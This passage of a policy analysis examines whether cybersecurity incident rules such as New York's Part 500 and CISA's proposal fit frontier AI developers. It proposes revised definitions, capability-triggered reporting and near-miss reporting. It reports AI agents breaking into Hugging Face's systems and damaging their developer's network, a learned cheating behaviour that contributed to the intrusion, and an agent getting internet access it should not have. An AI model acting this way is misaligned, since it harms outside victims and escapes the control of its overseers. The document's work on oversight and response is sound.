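Under CISA's proposal, the theft of model weights would almost certainly qualify as a substantial incident, because a large-scale data breach or other "meaningful exfiltration of data" typically does. This would be a real change for AI developers, who would have three days to report a theft even if nobody had been hurt.

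A developer would usually have nothing to report in the other four cases. When a customer misuses a model, the harm falls on somebody else, and a worrying test result has not yet jeopardised any system. CISA explains that a service provider does not have to report an incident just because it harmed customers. A covered provider must report only if it suffers one of the four effects itself, which can happen when an incident harms so many customers that it substantially disrupts the provider's own business. By the same reasoning, if a developer's agent broke into a hospital, only the hospital would have to report it.

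The proposal also excludes incidents that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of the system's owner. CISA's example is a cloud company that authorises a security test of its own systems, and the test accidentally cuts off customers. Neither the company nor its customers would have to report. A developer might claim this exclusion if agents in a hacking test damaged its own network, as happened at OpenAI in early July 2026. The exclusion would not cover the intrusion at Hugging Face, which had not asked anyone to test its systems.

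### Where the fit breaks down

A paying customer who misuses a model has permission to use it, but not for that purpose. Security teams usually look for unauthorised access, and the access logs of a misused model show none. The word "misuse" in Part 500 might cover this case, but it more naturally describes an employee looking up a neighbour's bank account. AI agents create a similar difficulty. Licensed companies must monitor their authorised users, but the definitions in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* limit authorised users to individuals and organisations, which excludes an AI agent with a valid password.

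Part 500 and the federal proposal also measure an incident's seriousness mainly by damage to the company itself. Section 500.16 requires a root cause analysis that covers "what business impact it had", but a model could help someone poison a town's water without affecting the developer's business until the press reported it. A developer that ranked incidents by business impact alone would rank the poisoning below an afternoon-long outage of its billing system.

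When a test result reveals the danger, it is hard to say when a deadline should start. A break-in happens at a particular time, even if the company discovers it later, but evidence of a capability builds up through a high score, a second test and an expert's attempt to use the model in practice. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion about Astra, and two careful companies could pick different days in that period as the start. There is also no intruder to remove or broken service to restore.

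Backups can make matters worse. Restoring a dangerous model from a backup brings back the same dangerous model, and every backup is another copy that the developer must guard, find and lock. Backups help mainly when someone has tampered with the weights or an update has gone wrong.

Engineers can usually fix a software flaw by changing particular lines of code and checking that the attack no longer works. They cannot remove a learned behaviour, such as the cheating that contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion, from a model's weights this way, though more training may make it rarer. The plan required by Part 500 must provide for an analysis of how the company will prevent a recurrence, but an honest developer may be able to report only how often the behaviour still occurs.

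Cybersecurity rules fit most awkwardly when the developer is the source of the attack. A company under attack wants the attacker gone and may welcome government help, but a company whose model carried out the attack has a reason to keep quiet, because its report could become evidence in a lawsuit. The federal proposal would require the reporting company to identify whoever it believes was responsible, which in this case would be itself. The developer also has the records the victim needs most, but neither rule directly requires it to contact a victim that is not its customer.

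### The case for adapting cybersecurity rules

Most of a good response is the same whatever caused the emergency. Somebody has to notice the problem, reach a person with authority, limit the damage and keep records. Part 500 requires a bank to define "levels of decision-making authority", so the bank has to settle who may approve a ransom payment. The same requirement would make an AI developer settle who may withdraw a model. A yearly test with the managers critical to the response would be as useful to a developer as to a bank.

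Many of OpenAI's failures in the summer of 2026 were ordinary, which supports this argument. Responders did not know what another team had seen in May, and staff lost track of a saved model. Part 500 has rules for comparable problems at financial companies. The largest companies generally have to centralize their logs and security alerts, and every licensed company has to keep an accurate inventory of its information systems, including each system's owner and location where applicable. A similar inventory of models might have helped OpenAI find the forgotten one sooner.

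Ee and colleagues argue that frontier AI developers should borrow methods from fields such as nuclear power and cybersecurity. Those fields use several layers of defence because failures can do serious damage, the systems are complex and nobody can foresee every threat, and the same is true of frontier AI. The paper recommends that developers start with a "functional" approach, which lists the activities an organisation must perform and the outcome each should achieve. Activities such as governance and protection against insiders help with unknown dangers as well as known ones. This is a good answer to the worry that AI emergencies are too new for old methods, since a company can put someone in charge before it knows what will go wrong.

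Applying this cybersecurity-based method to the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023 exposed gaps in governance, pre-release review, and post-release monitoring and incident response.

Separate AI rules could also waste time during an emergency. If a thief used stolen weights to injure someone, the developer might have to report to three American states, the EU's AI Office and CISA, once its rule is in force. The same few engineers would supply the facts for every report while still trying to contain the theft.

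Under the federal proposal, a report to another federal agency can replace a report to CISA if the information and deadline are substantially similar and that agency has an agreement with CISA. A report to New York would not count. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). An entirely separate AI regime would work against that effort.

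These arguments largely answer the objections about backups and causes that cannot be patched, because a developer can plan for a fallback as well as a backup, and a root cause analysis is worth writing even if the remedy is only partial. They also weaken the objection about unauthorised access, because a company can choose to use its plan in any emergency, however the law defines an incident.

They do not resolve the objections about outsiders, dangers without an event, or developers as the source of an attack. In those cases, a company that would rather do nothing may have no duty to act. Ee and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. Their "threat-based" approach, which catalogues attackers' methods, deals only with adversaries, so it would not cover a test result that no adversary caused.

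Gekker and colleagues go further and argue that older cybersecurity practices alone cannot fully deal with frontier AI. Some of them disclose a conflict of interest because they work for companies that sell AI security services, but they are probably right. The experts they consulted ranked planning for AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure fifth for cost-effectiveness, and OpenAI's agents did much the same thing in July.

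### Rewriting the definitions

The smallest revision would keep section 500.16 and change only the parts written for a bank defending itself. The right-hand column below illustrates such a revision, which no regulator has proposed.

| Section 500.16 for financial companies | A version for frontier developers |
|---|---|
| Respond to events that materially affect the company's own systems or business | The same, plus serious harm to others involving the company's model, and any finding that a model may have crossed a capability threshold |
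| Recover from backups | The same, plus a list of every copy of each model, a tested way to lock them all, and a fallback for customers who need one |
| Analyse the cause and the business impact | The same, plus the harm to others and how often the fault still occurs after the repair |
| Plan external communications | The same, plus a deadline for calling anyone whose systems the model entered |

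New York's DIGIT office could try to adopt something like this under its rule-making power. The roles, training and yearly test could stay as they are.

A wider definition of a reportable incident needs a limit. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse in a year. If each ban required a report, one company would send the state about 16 a week, and officials might miss a serious one. The state AI laws are too narrow on stolen weights, because they require a report only after somebody is hurt. A reasonable compromise would be to require reports when a model has helped someone enter a real organisation's systems, or when there are credible signs that a user is preparing to kill people.

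### Starting the clock with a capability finding

A rule could require developers to respond when they can no longer rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI acted on that standard voluntarily when it restricted Astra on 7 August. The rule could require developers to limit access and tighten protection of the weights within a day or two, then tell the government within a set time.

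The federal proposal offers a useful precedent for acting on incomplete evidence. A company that does not yet know what caused an incident would still have to report it if it reasonably believes that someone may have acted without lawful authority. CISA argues that waiting for confirmation would greatly undermine the rule, which is meant to warn others in time. The same reasoning applies to a model that may be able to attack well-defended systems.

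A developer that must act on bad test results has a reason to test less. It also writes its own thresholds, so it could set them high. A regulator could therefore require tests at fixed points, such as before each release and before staff start using a new model inside the company. Part 500 similarly requires most licensed companies to run penetration tests at least once a year, but annual tests are too infrequent for companies that release several models a year.

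The government would also need to act on the reports. Ee and colleagues recommend that CISA assess how frontier AI could affect the ten most vulnerable functions that the country depends on, and repeat this at least every one to two years. CISA could also update the assessment immediately in response to a capability report.

### Reporting near misses

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face, and other developers could have learned from those warnings. An agent that gets internet access it should not have is close to a serious incident even if it does no harm.

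American pilots can report a near miss in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish an accidental violation that a pilot reports promptly. A similar system for AI could remove the company's name from each report and share the lessons with every developer. It should exclude incidents that harmed outsiders, or companies might use it to avoid telling victims.

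There are only a few frontier developers, so competitors might guess which one wrote a report. Reporting also depends on communication inside each company, because staff cannot report a warning they never received.

### Lessons from drugs and nuclear plants

Drug-safety rules cover harm to people outside the company, which is where cybersecurity rules are weakest. In the United States, a drug company must report a harmful event in a patient to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days if the event is both serious and unexpected. The duty applies even if the company has not established that the drug caused the event, and it includes overdoses and abuse. A similar rule for AI would cover misuse by a paying customer without anyone having to decide whether the customer's access was authorised.

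The victim of a cyberattack rarely knows which model the attacker used, whereas doctors usually know which drug a patient took. CrowdStrike could name the models in the South Korean bank intrusions because the attacker had left his records on the open internet. Monitoring based on victims' reports would therefore miss many cases, and developers would still have to search their own logs.

Nuclear regulation is a better model than cybersecurity rules for dangers that have not yet caused an incident. Under long-standing US rules, a company that supplies safety-related parts to nuclear plants must report a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard, even if nothing has gone wrong. Directors and responsible officers can face personal penalties if they knowingly fail to report. The overhaul ordered in 2025 could change these rules. An AI law could likewise make a named executive responsible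 for reporting a dangerous capability, which would give that executive a strong reason to attend the exercises.

Inspectors can compare a nuclear part with a detailed specification, but general-purpose models have no comparable specification, so regulators would have to accept more disagreement about what counts as a defect, at least at first. Personal penalties might also encourage executives to avoid learning about problems, so they would have to be combined with compulsory testing.

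None of these fixes lets a developer recall a downloadable model, and a rule triggered by the first attack takes effect too late to stop people from copying it. Developers therefore have to make the response decision before they publish the model. Executives could rehearse this decision by assuming the model will prove more dangerous than the tests suggest, then deciding whether they would still release it.
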